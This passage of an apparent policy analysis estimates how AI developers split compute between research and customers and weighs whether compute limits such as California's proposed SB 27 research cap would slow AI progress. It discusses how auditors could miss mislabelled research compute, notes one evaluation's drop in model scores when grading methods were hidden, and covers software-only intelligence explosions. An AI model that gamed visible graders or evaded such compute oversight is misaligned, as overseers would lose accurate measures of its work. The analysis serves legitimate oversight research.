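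OpenAI valued this usage at the prices outside customers pay, which normally include a profit margin, so the chips probably cost less. To take invented numbers, if 1,000 researchers used $2,000 a day each for 250 days a year, the total would be $500 million, or 1% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling about every month. Four more doublings would raise the hypothetical 1% to 16%. Growth that fast can't last long, but it could make an annual account badly out of date before it was published.

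Anthropic estimated that in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, AI-driven research and development took about 12% of its research compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Such percentages depend heavily on what one counts. An agent may use little compute to write an experiment that occupies a thousand chips for a day. If the experiment counts as the agent's work, the AI-driven share could become very large as agents start more of the experiments.

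It seems best to classify internal inference by purpose and report it on a separate line. Research agents then count as research, while a model that drafts contracts for the legal department does not. Some cases are still unclear, such as an agent that improves software used by both researchers and customers, or the monitoring of other agents.

### The share of final training runs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of research compute spending that went to the final training runs of released models at three companies. Two of them, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. For the third, OpenAI, Denain and Wu used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024.

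| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies did not release. Because companies pay for a model's development some months before they release it, Denain and Wu compared each period's spending with the models that came out one quarter later. They took the size of each final run from Epoch AI's database of models and converted it into dollars:

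cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The peak speed is that of Nvidia's H800 with 16-bit numbers, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower connections. With 16-bit numbers, both chips run at half the 8-bit speed that defines an H100-equivalent. MiniMax-M2 was the only model in the sample trained with 8-bit numbers.

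Take a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the European threshold, with 25% utilisation and a price of $2 an hour:

10²⁵ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 11.2 million chip-hours

11.2 million × $2 ≈ $22 million

Denain and Wu judged that utilisation could plausibly range from 15% to 35%, and prices from $1.50 to $3.00. The same run would cost $12 million at 35% utilisation and a price of $1.50, but $56 million at 15% and $3.00. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with randomly drawn values so that their results would reflect this uncertainty.

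Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because it is largely inference, which uses the chips less fully. The article puts utilisation at 5% to 20% in the main text but at 1% to 10% in the appendix. At 5%, the 10²⁵ FLOP in the example would cost $112 million. The choice of utilisation figure matters more as developers devote more of their training to reinforcement learning.

The Chinese figures have other weaknesses. Because MiniMax disclosed too little about its video model Hailuo 02, Denain and Wu could only estimate that training it cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share for final runs from 22.6% to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes any spending on experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's figure for research spending includes rented compute but not the hardware the company owns, so its true share for final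 runs may be lower than 12.3%.

These errors could change the ranking of the three companies but are less likely to change the main finding. The final runs would make up half of research spending only if they cost more than twice the estimate at MiniMax, four times the estimate at Z.ai and five times the estimate at OpenAI.

A company behind the frontier can copy methods that others have already tested, so it probably experiments less and uses a larger share of its compute for final training runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, fits this pattern. Z.ai does not, since its share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds generally. If it does, a rule based on total research spending would cover pioneers more fully than imitators, who can reach a similar result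 with a much smaller budget.

### Dollars and operations

Research's share of compute spending can differ a lot from its share of the operations performed. During experiments, chips sit idle while researchers wait for results, look for errors or restart failed jobs, and the company still pays for those hours. The company plans a final training run more carefully and keeps the hardware busier.

Suppose a developer spends 10% of its research budget on final runs with 30% utilisation and 90% on other research with 15%, and pays the same hourly price for both. The final runs then account for

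(10 × 0.30) ÷ (10 × 0.30 + 90 × 0.15) ≈ 18%

of the operations. The 9.6% for OpenAI is therefore probably an underestimate of the final runs' share of research operations, although much low-utilisation reinforcement learning in the final runs would pull the other way. Denain and Wu give no figures for operations, because nobody outside the companies knows how efficiently they run their experiments.

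Measuring compute by spending can also distort the account, because a developer that rents chips at short notice pays more for the same computing. Counting chip-hours avoids this problem and matches what an inspector samples, but it treats old and new chips as equal unless the hours are converted into H100-equivalents.

### Research and customers in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's cloud bill for 2024 was about $6.8 billion. Research accounted for $5 billion, or roughly three quarters of the bill, and final training runs accounted for about 7%. In 2025, compute was split roughly evenly between research and inference. If spending was split the same way, research received about $8 billion that year, over 50% more than in 2024, even though its share fell.

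For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on figures that The Information published in December 2025. Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion for the year and a gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers cost

$4.5 billion × (1 − 0.40) = $2.7 billion.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which it takes to be all of the company's research compute. That is 60% of Anthropic's $6.8 billion compute budget. The same method puts research at 79% of compute spending at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and 95% at Z.ai in the first half of that year. Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative" because they rest on second-hand reports, and the gross margin may include costs other than compute.

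Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public has since provided better data. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the spending went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to an estimate in Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The share spent on serving customers in 2025 was 40%. Different methods may explain part of the fall, but there is no sign that rapid sales growth crowded out research.

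The amended filing of November added the third quarter, when Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, more than in the first half of the year. Spending over the nine months was $18.808 billion, up from $4.381 billion a year earlier, according to the investment research firm Sacra. That 4.3-fold increase is close to Epoch AI's finding that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023.

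Part of the recent increase reflects higher prices. Anthropic said that $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute came under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its long-term contracts (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). If the premium were 50%, the quarter's $9.9 billion would have bought as much compute as $8.2 billion at long-term prices.

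Spending on compute and infrastructure rose from 48% to 58% of revenue between the second and third quarters. This includes research as well as the cost of serving customers, so a company that doubled its experiments would report a higher percentage even if each customer cost less to serve than before.

### What a regulator would miss

A rule that applied only to final training runs would have covered about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. A rule that applied to every run above a threshold, whether or not the model was released, would also cover the largest experiments, but a great deal of research would still fall below the threshold. At 30% utilisation, OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 amounts to about 3.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year. About half of that goes to research, which is enough for 160 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or 16,000 experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP. The company could also use much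 of it to run agents and generate synthetic data, which involves no training run until someone uses the results in one.

Restricting one kind of research may also just move the compute to another. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it confined work on the model to more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. OpenAI calculates that the increase offset about 85% of the decline, which implies that total allocation for the work it analysed fell by only about 2%. The restriction served its purpose of reducing work on Astra, but it would have been a poor way to slow OpenAI's research as a whole.

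A regulator cannot tell from a data centre's size whether its compute is used for research. xAI built Colossus 1 and used it for its own models, then agreed in 2026 to rent the whole site, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. The change of tenant did not affect the site's capacity. Even a complete record of one site can leave out most of a company's compute. Anthropic's largest campus at the end of 2025, in Indiana, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or 40% of the company's estimated total.

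To measure research's share of compute, an auditor would need the developer's own job records from every site it owns or rents. The auditor could compare the total compute in those records with an estimate of the developer's capacity based on power and spending. This would reveal large omissions, but not research that the developer had mislabelled, for example by recording its AI agents' work as customer use. Customer bills offer a partial check on such labels, since customers' use should bring in revenue. The check is weaker at OpenAI, where hundreds of millions of people use the free version of ChatGPT.

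In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they allocate compute, and announced that Anthropic would let independent evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company. With that access, they could look at what an agent was doing. But unless a law requires such reports, each developer can choose its own categories and decide when to stop publishing.

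## How far AI progress depends on compute

A compute account shows how much computing a developer devotes to research, but not what that computing achieves. To judge a limit on data centres, a regulator needs to know how much more slowly a developer's models would improve if it lost half of its research compute. The limit would slow progress greatly if the models improved half as fast, but would do little if researchers could make up most of the loss by choosing their experiments better. No frontier developer has published a test of this, so the evidence is indirect.

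### Compute and research labour

AI research needs compute to run experiments, and labour to think of them, write the code and interpret the results. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and bus drivers. Below 1 they are complements, so extra labour achieves less and less without extra compute. Above 1 they are substitutes.

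The usual formula is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With C for compute, L for labour and w for the weight of compute,

research output = (w × Cᵖ + (1 − w) × Lᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1) ÷ σ.

At σ = 1 it becomes Cʷ × L^(1−w).

Suppose that compute and labour have equal weights and both start at 1, and that automation then multiplies labour by ten. At an elasticity of 0.5, p is −1 and research output is

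1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 1 + 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.82.

If the developer then loses half its compute, output falls to

1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.95,

which is 48% less. At an elasticity of 2, the same cut costs only 14%.

| Elasticity | Output after labour grows tenfold | Loss from halving compute before automation | Loss from halving compute after automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 33% | 48% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 29% | 29% |
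| 2 | 4.3 | 27% | 14% |

Automating research makes compute more important if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, because researchers with plenty of ideas have to wait for chips. If the elasticity is above 1, they can use the extra labour to manage with fewer experiments. Before automation, the predicted loss is nearly the same for all three elasticities, so the years when people did all the research are a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

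The table holds labour constant when compute is cut, but AI agents also run on chips. If nine of the ten units of labour are agents that use research compute, halving all research compute leaves 5.5 units of labour. The loss is then 50% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 46% at an elasticity of 2. The elasticity therefore affects the loss much more under a rule that limits only experiments than under one that limits all research compute at a highly automated company.

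### Estimates from four companies

Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses this change to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. The more a company responds to cheaper compute by giving each employee more of it, the higher the estimated elasticity. The data consist of 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year.

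Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research at 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. They then replaced the amount of research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, because experiments may have to grow with the models to be informative. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which labour cannot replace compute. With equal weights on compute and labour, and ten times as much labour as compute, halving compute would reduce research output by 11% at an elasticity of 2.58 and by 50% at zero.

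The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also fragile. It dropped to 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements, when they calculated the price of compute another way.

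The choice between the two versions also affects which rule would work. If only near-frontier experiments count, a rule that halved research compute but left final training runs alone would halve the number of such experiments. A rule that halved compute for both would leave the number unchanged, because frontier models, and therefore the experiments, would be smaller too.

Whitfill and Wu were mainly interested in a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In their model, this is plausible if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion requires each discovery to make the next so much easier that even a constant number of human researchers would set one off, which they consider unlikely. A freeze on data centres might therefore prevent an explosion or fail to, depending on the elasticity,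 which nobody has measured well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu later wrote with seven others, calls the 2025 estimates inconclusive.

### How much compute past discoveries took

Another approach is to look at how much compute researchers used to make important discoveries. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. For each one, he added up the computation in the original publication's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

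The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 working with 16-bit numbers could perform in about 37 hours at 30% utilisation. Its inventors used one machine with eight older GPUs. A quarter of the innovations needed negligible computation, although some of these still needed a lot of hardware. For example, testing ZeRO, a method of splitting a model's training across many chips, required the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

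Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. About half would have needed no more total computation than was used to train the 2019 model GPT-2. About half would also have been possible with no more than 8 H100s, half the size of the smallest cluster that MIRI's proposed agreement would register. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

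This is good evidence that useful ideas can come from small clusters, but his figures leave out much of the compute that research takes:

- Publications seldom report failed experiments, and a developer has to pay for those too.
- Other teams often tested an innovation at larger scale later, and Barnett counted only the work that introduced it.
- OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep many of their methods secret, and innovations from their largest clusters may have needed more compute.
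- He studied only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and not the reinforcement learning that has since become so important.

Barnett's method also has a bias in the other direction. He thinks it overstates what a cap would have prevented, because researchers had no reason to save compute when it was plentiful. Under a cap, they could have run smaller experiments or let them run for longer.

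The computation needed for each innovation also rose about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. That hardware would still draw only about a megawatt, and outsiders can rarely find a site that small.

### Improvements that pay off only at scale

An algorithmic innovation can take little compute to discover and still be of little use without a large data centre. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a paper from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined how the benefit of known innovations changes with the size of the training run. Most gave a modest benefit that was similar at every size, but two became far more valuable as runs grew. The first was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the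 transformer. The second was Chinchilla, a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, named after the model that demonstrated it.

The group extrapolates that these two changes account for 91% of the total efficiency gains at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. It calls this the compute frontier of 2025, although training Grok 4 took about 2,500 times as much compute. All the other innovations the group tested gave less than a tenfold gain combined.

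Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* draws out what this means for the speed of progress. As developers moved to larger runs, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. Had every run stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold. Over eight years, this is the difference between

21,400^(1/8) ≈ 3.5-fold a year and 155^(1/8) ≈ 1.9-fold a year.

Most of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so progress would be even slower in a period without a comparable breakthrough. A fixed limit on training runs would then remain effective for longer than its supporters have assumed. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, concludes that there would also be less need to restrict research.

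Later studies strengthen the case. MIT FutureTech had treated mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, as a 2-fold gain at any scale. Forethought cites two other papers that put the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold and found that it grows with the size of the training run.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They divided innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at any size, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. On small versions of GPT-2, three compute-independent innovations together reduced the compute needed for the same result by a factor of up to 3.5. Compute-dependent innovations made the smallest models worse and matched the standard design only as size increased. From published results, they estimated that the transformer gives a 20- to 50-fold gain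 at larger scale.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) suggests that compute-dependent innovations may account for about 99% of the total gain so far. That figure is less secure than the paper's experimental results. The largest model in the experiments had about 165 million weights, and the classification of innovations as compute-dependent or not relies heavily on the literature.

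These studies conflict with Barnett's less than they seem to. He measured how much compute it took to try each innovation for the first time, and weighted all of them equally. MIT FutureTech and the Chicago researchers measured how much each innovation helped at different scales of compute. Sanderson and colleagues say that researchers may first identify a compute-dependent innovation in a small experiment. Someone with only 8 H100s could have invented the transformer, but would have needed more compute to get most of its advantage.

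It is still disputed whether researchers with little compute would have recognised the best ideas. The transformer was already about six times as efficient as the LSTM in tiny runs. But the Chinchilla rule offers no advantage at 10²⁰ FLOP, and multi-query attention, which saves memory, seemed to have little benefit in the small models on which researchers first tested it. Josephson therefore expects hardware controls to slow the discovery and testing of the most valuable innovations, but not to stop progress. Barnett's list cannot refute this, because it leaves out later tests at scale.

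Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is a fair answer to anyone who expects an 8-chip cap to be harmless, but it also suggests that experiments far smaller than a final training run are often sufficient.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines how companies measure progress. A company that compares today's methods with those of 2017 credits the new methods with much of the benefit of larger training runs. This error is smaller if the company compares its methods with those of a few months earlier, because the size of its runs, and the advantage that comes from size, have changed much less. Davidson guesses that companies use the more recent comparison and that their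 figures for recent progress are only slightly inflated. He wants them to publish the data that would show whether he is right.

The evidence above concerns how well models predict text. Reinforcement learning has contributed many of the recent gains in reasoning, but nobody has published a comparable measurement for it. Forethought thinks the benefits of reinforcement learning probably depend on scale too, since a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes.

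### An AI that needs fewer experiments

A researcher who chooses better experiments can do more with the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every AI tested, runs the experiments on a single H100, using up to 40 hours of the chip's time per attempt.

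Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. If the expert reaches a certain score in 40 hours of chip time and a model reaches it in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, including their pay.

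The multiplier of the best models, which reflects how quickly they match experts, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months across both periods, so their advantage over experts in the end result is growing much more slowly.

For a developer that had relied on human judgement, a multiplier of 2.3 would more than offset the loss of half its experimental compute:

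2.3 × 0.5 = 1.15.

Compute would still matter even if AI helped developers choose better experiments. A competitor with the same AI and twice the chips could run twice as many well-chosen experiments. A limit on compute would make a developer's research slower than it would have been without the limit, even if that research went faster than the year before.

The experiments also suggest that more reasoning may partly substitute for experimental compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning while its experiments ran, it used experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently, and the total cost rose by 53%. The interval for the efficiency estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the improvement may be due to chance. If it is real, a developer with too few chips for experiments could make up some of the shortfall by running more inference, though that also needs chips.

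It is uncertain how far these results apply to frontier research. The tasks have clear scores and fit on one chip, whereas large developers run many experiments at once on far more hardware. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but four tasks are too few to rule out chance. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a genuinely new component. The human experts produced none either, so the lack of new components may be due to the tasks as much as the models.

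### Anthropic's acceleration

The most detailed outside study of research at a frontier developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

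The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

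METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration in AI progress. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

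Training compute is only part of a developer's research compute, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave too little weight to the rest. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to buy more compute to test their additional ideas. He uses a formula proposed by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

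If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth in output, measured on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this share by METR's 80% gives 44%. Tadepalli himself concludes that AI's share falls below half. He says this result does not depend on the particular formula and takes it as an argument for limiting research compute.

The objection is plausible, given how fast Anthropic's spending on compute has grown. But the division between AI and compute depends partly on definitions, because AI assistance also uses compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A limit on research compute would restrict both AI agents and the experiments they propose.

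One of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety commitments depends on what is speeding up AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold applies when progress is twice as fast as the earlier pace and the speed-up is plausibly due to automation instead of compute or other inputs.

### Could progress accelerate on fixed hardware?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the feedback from better AI to faster research could sustain an acceleration without more staff or chips. In their model, this happens if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

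- The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have grown about threefold a year, so they set it at 1.
- The effect of AI capability on research effort, meaning how much more research gets done when the capabilities index rises by one point.
- The effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, which they put at 6.5. A doubling of efficiency then raises the index by about 4.5 points.

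The condition therefore holds if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 9% since the launch of coding agents. The product is then

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6.

By this calculation, a freeze on compute and staff would make progress slow down over time, but the margin is small. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that algorithmic efficiency may be improving tenfold a year. If so, with research effort still growing threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the product about 1.2, enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Their result is therefore a weak reason to expect a freeze to work in late 2026, and a weaker one to expect it to work later, because they think the 9% is rising.

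### Assessing what a facility contributes

A regulator deciding whether to license or close a particular site needs an estimate for that site. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's Indiana campus held about 40% of the company's compute. Suppose that Anthropic had lost it, that research and customers had shared the loss equally, and that research labour had stayed the same. By Greenblatt's formula, software progress would have fallen to

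0.6^0.45 ≈ 79%

of its previous rate, a loss of 21%. The CES function with equal weights and tenfold labour gives a loss of 38% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 11% at an elasticity of 2. If agents running at the site did most of the research labour, the loss would be close to 40% whatever the elasticity.

Anthropic could also have moved research to its remaining chips. Research used about 60% of its compute in 2025, so the other sites could barely have fit all of it if the company had stopped serving customers. How much a site contributes therefore depends on what its owner would give up to replace it, which an inspector cannot learn from the site alone.

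Spending records provide a first estimate of how sensitive research is to compute. A company that divides its budget well keeps buying compute until another dollar of it adds no more to research than another dollar of salaries. Compute's share of research spending then measures that sensitivity. If the share is 60%, losing 1% of the compute reduces research effort by about 0.6%. This method works only for small changes, and it relies on managers' beliefs about the value of compute, which may be wrong. It also fails when a company can't buy as many chips as it wants at the market price. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of spending that goes to inference for research.

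Job records would allow a more direct assessment. An auditor could trace each improvement in a released model to the experiments behind it and see which site ran them. This would repeat Barnett's study with the failed experiments and large-scale tests included. It would be hard to decide how much credit a failed experiment deserves, since ruling out a bad idea is often useful. The records would also show only where the work was done, not whether it could have been done elsewhere. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify how companies allocate their compute, which would at least make such records harder to falsify.

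Cunningham and colleagues suggest surveying research managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice of both. Such a survey would be cheap, but the differences may be too small to judge. In the equal-weights example, doubling the researchers raises output by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2. With ten times the researchers, output would be 1.8 times as high in the first case and 4.3 times as high in the second. That difference is much easier to judge, but managers would have less experience to base their answers on. They also have an interest in the result if they think it will affect their budget or their regulation.

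A company could test how far its progress depends on compute by randomly assigning extra compute to some teams, extra labour to others, and both or neither to the rest. Random assignment would rule out the possibility that the best teams received the most chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider such an experiment ideal but expensive, and suggest replacing some of the human labour with AI agents. Even then, the results would be imprecise. TasteVal had six attempts at most of its eight tasks, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 5.5 was almost four times the lower end. Experiments on small teams also can't show what happens when an entire company can no longer test ideas at large scale.

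Compute sometimes changes for reasons that have little to do with research, which creates natural experiments. Abilene and Colossus 2 both reached a gigawatt about four months later than Epoch AI had predicted, and Anthropic gained about 300,000 H100-equivalents when it rented Colossus 1. An analyst could compare the pace of improvement before and after such a change with the pace at companies whose capacity grew as planned. But companies usually see delays coming and rent chips elsewhere, and the effect on released models may take months to appear. OpenAI's eleven-day pause was probably too short to study this way.

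Export controls are a longer natural experiment. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million on faster chips to train a Llama model that was no better. Sanderson and colleagues take this as a sign that controls cannot stop progress. The comparison is weak evidence about how much controls slow progress, because DeepSeek attracted attention by succeeding, and nobody knows what it would have built with more chips. Its chief executive said money had never been the company's problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

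## A limit on research compute: California's SB 27

Export controls limit how many chips a developer can get. A government could instead limit how much of a developer's computing goes into building better models. On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), which would do this. While a compute threshold applies to one training run at a time, SB 27 would apply to most of what a large developer does to improve its models, including experiments and the AI agents that run them.

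California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sponsors the bill with two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. It is still a proposal, and its two most important numbers are blank. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January 2027. Other lawmakers introduced related bills on the same day as SB 27. The package described in KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which would go much further than SB 27.

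### What the bill would require

SB 27 covers "very large frontier developers", which *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes as companies that have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues write for the AI Futures Project and have advised the Secure AI Project on the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic would easily meet the spending condition, since each has spent more than $4 billion in a year on research compute alone. MiniMax and Z.ai probably would not, since each has spent less than $250 million.

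| Provision | Start | Still blank |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the share of compute used for frontier research | 1 April 2027 | The percentage |
| Waiting period before a new model may do frontier research | 1 April 2027 | The length |
| Further powers for the state's Office of Emergency Services | July 2027 | |
| Independent verification of the developers' reports | 1 October 2028 | |

The cap covers training, experiments and running AI agents for research. A developer could use the rest of its compute to serve customers or work on safety.

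During the waiting period, a developer may train a new model further, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve the developer's architectures or training processes. The period runs from the last change to the model's weights, so further training restarts it. A developer could presumably leave one copy unchanged until the period ends while continuing to train another.

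Developers would have to publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" showing how they divide their compute among research, customers and risk mitigation. The reports would also describe what the developer's models can do and include surveys of staff on how much AI speeds up their work.

The Office of Emergency Services could require a minimum share of compute for safety, lengthen the delay before models do research, or limit the pace of progress in other ways. It would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

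### A cap on the share and a cap on the amount

A developer might have a million H100-equivalents and use half of them for research. If the law capped that share at 25%, the developer's research compute would immediately fall from 500,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents. Under Greenblatt's formula, software progress would at first slow by about 27% if research labour stayed the same.

But the fleet keeps growing. If it quadruples every year, as OpenAI's roughly did in 2025, it doubles in six months, and a quarter of two million is 500,000 again. The cap therefore sets research compute back by a fixed time:

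delay = ln(old share ÷ new share) ÷ ln(yearly growth of the fleet)

ln(0.50 ÷ 0.25) ÷ ln(4) = 0.5 years.

An absolute cap would instead fix the amount of research compute, here at 250,000 H100-equivalents.

| Time after the cap | Whole fleet | Research without a cap | Research with a 25% share | Research with an absolute cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 million | 500,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
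| 6 months | 2 million | 1 million | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| 1 year | 4 million | 2 million | 1 million | 250,000 |
| 2 years | 16 million | 8 million | 4 million | 250,000 |

With the share cap, the developer always has half as much research compute as it would without a cap, and reaches any given amount six months later. With the absolute cap, it has an eighth as much after one year and less than a thirtieth after two, when research would take up under 2% of its fleet. A legislature would have to keep raising an absolute cap to keep the slowdown modest, and would have to halve SB 27's permitted share every six months to hold research compute constant.

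The two caps also affect competition differently. A share cap roughly preserves the ranking of the covered companies, whereas an absolute cap stops the leader and lets smaller rivals catch up. Under a 25% share cap, a company can add one chip for research only if it finds other work for three more. This suits a company with many paying customers, but a young developer with good researchers and few customers would find it expensive.

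Larsen and Dean, who proposed a cap of this kind three weeks before Becker introduced his bill, estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Their example of a company without a cap spends 64% of its compute on research into capabilities and 19% on customers. Going from 64% to 15% with a fleet that quadruples yearly gives

ln(0.64 ÷ 0.15) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 1.05 years,

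which is close to their estimate. The agreement is only a rough check, because the formula gives the delay in compute. Progress might lose less time than that, since researchers could choose their experiments better, or more, since weaker models would be less help in building their successors.

### How much a waiting period delays

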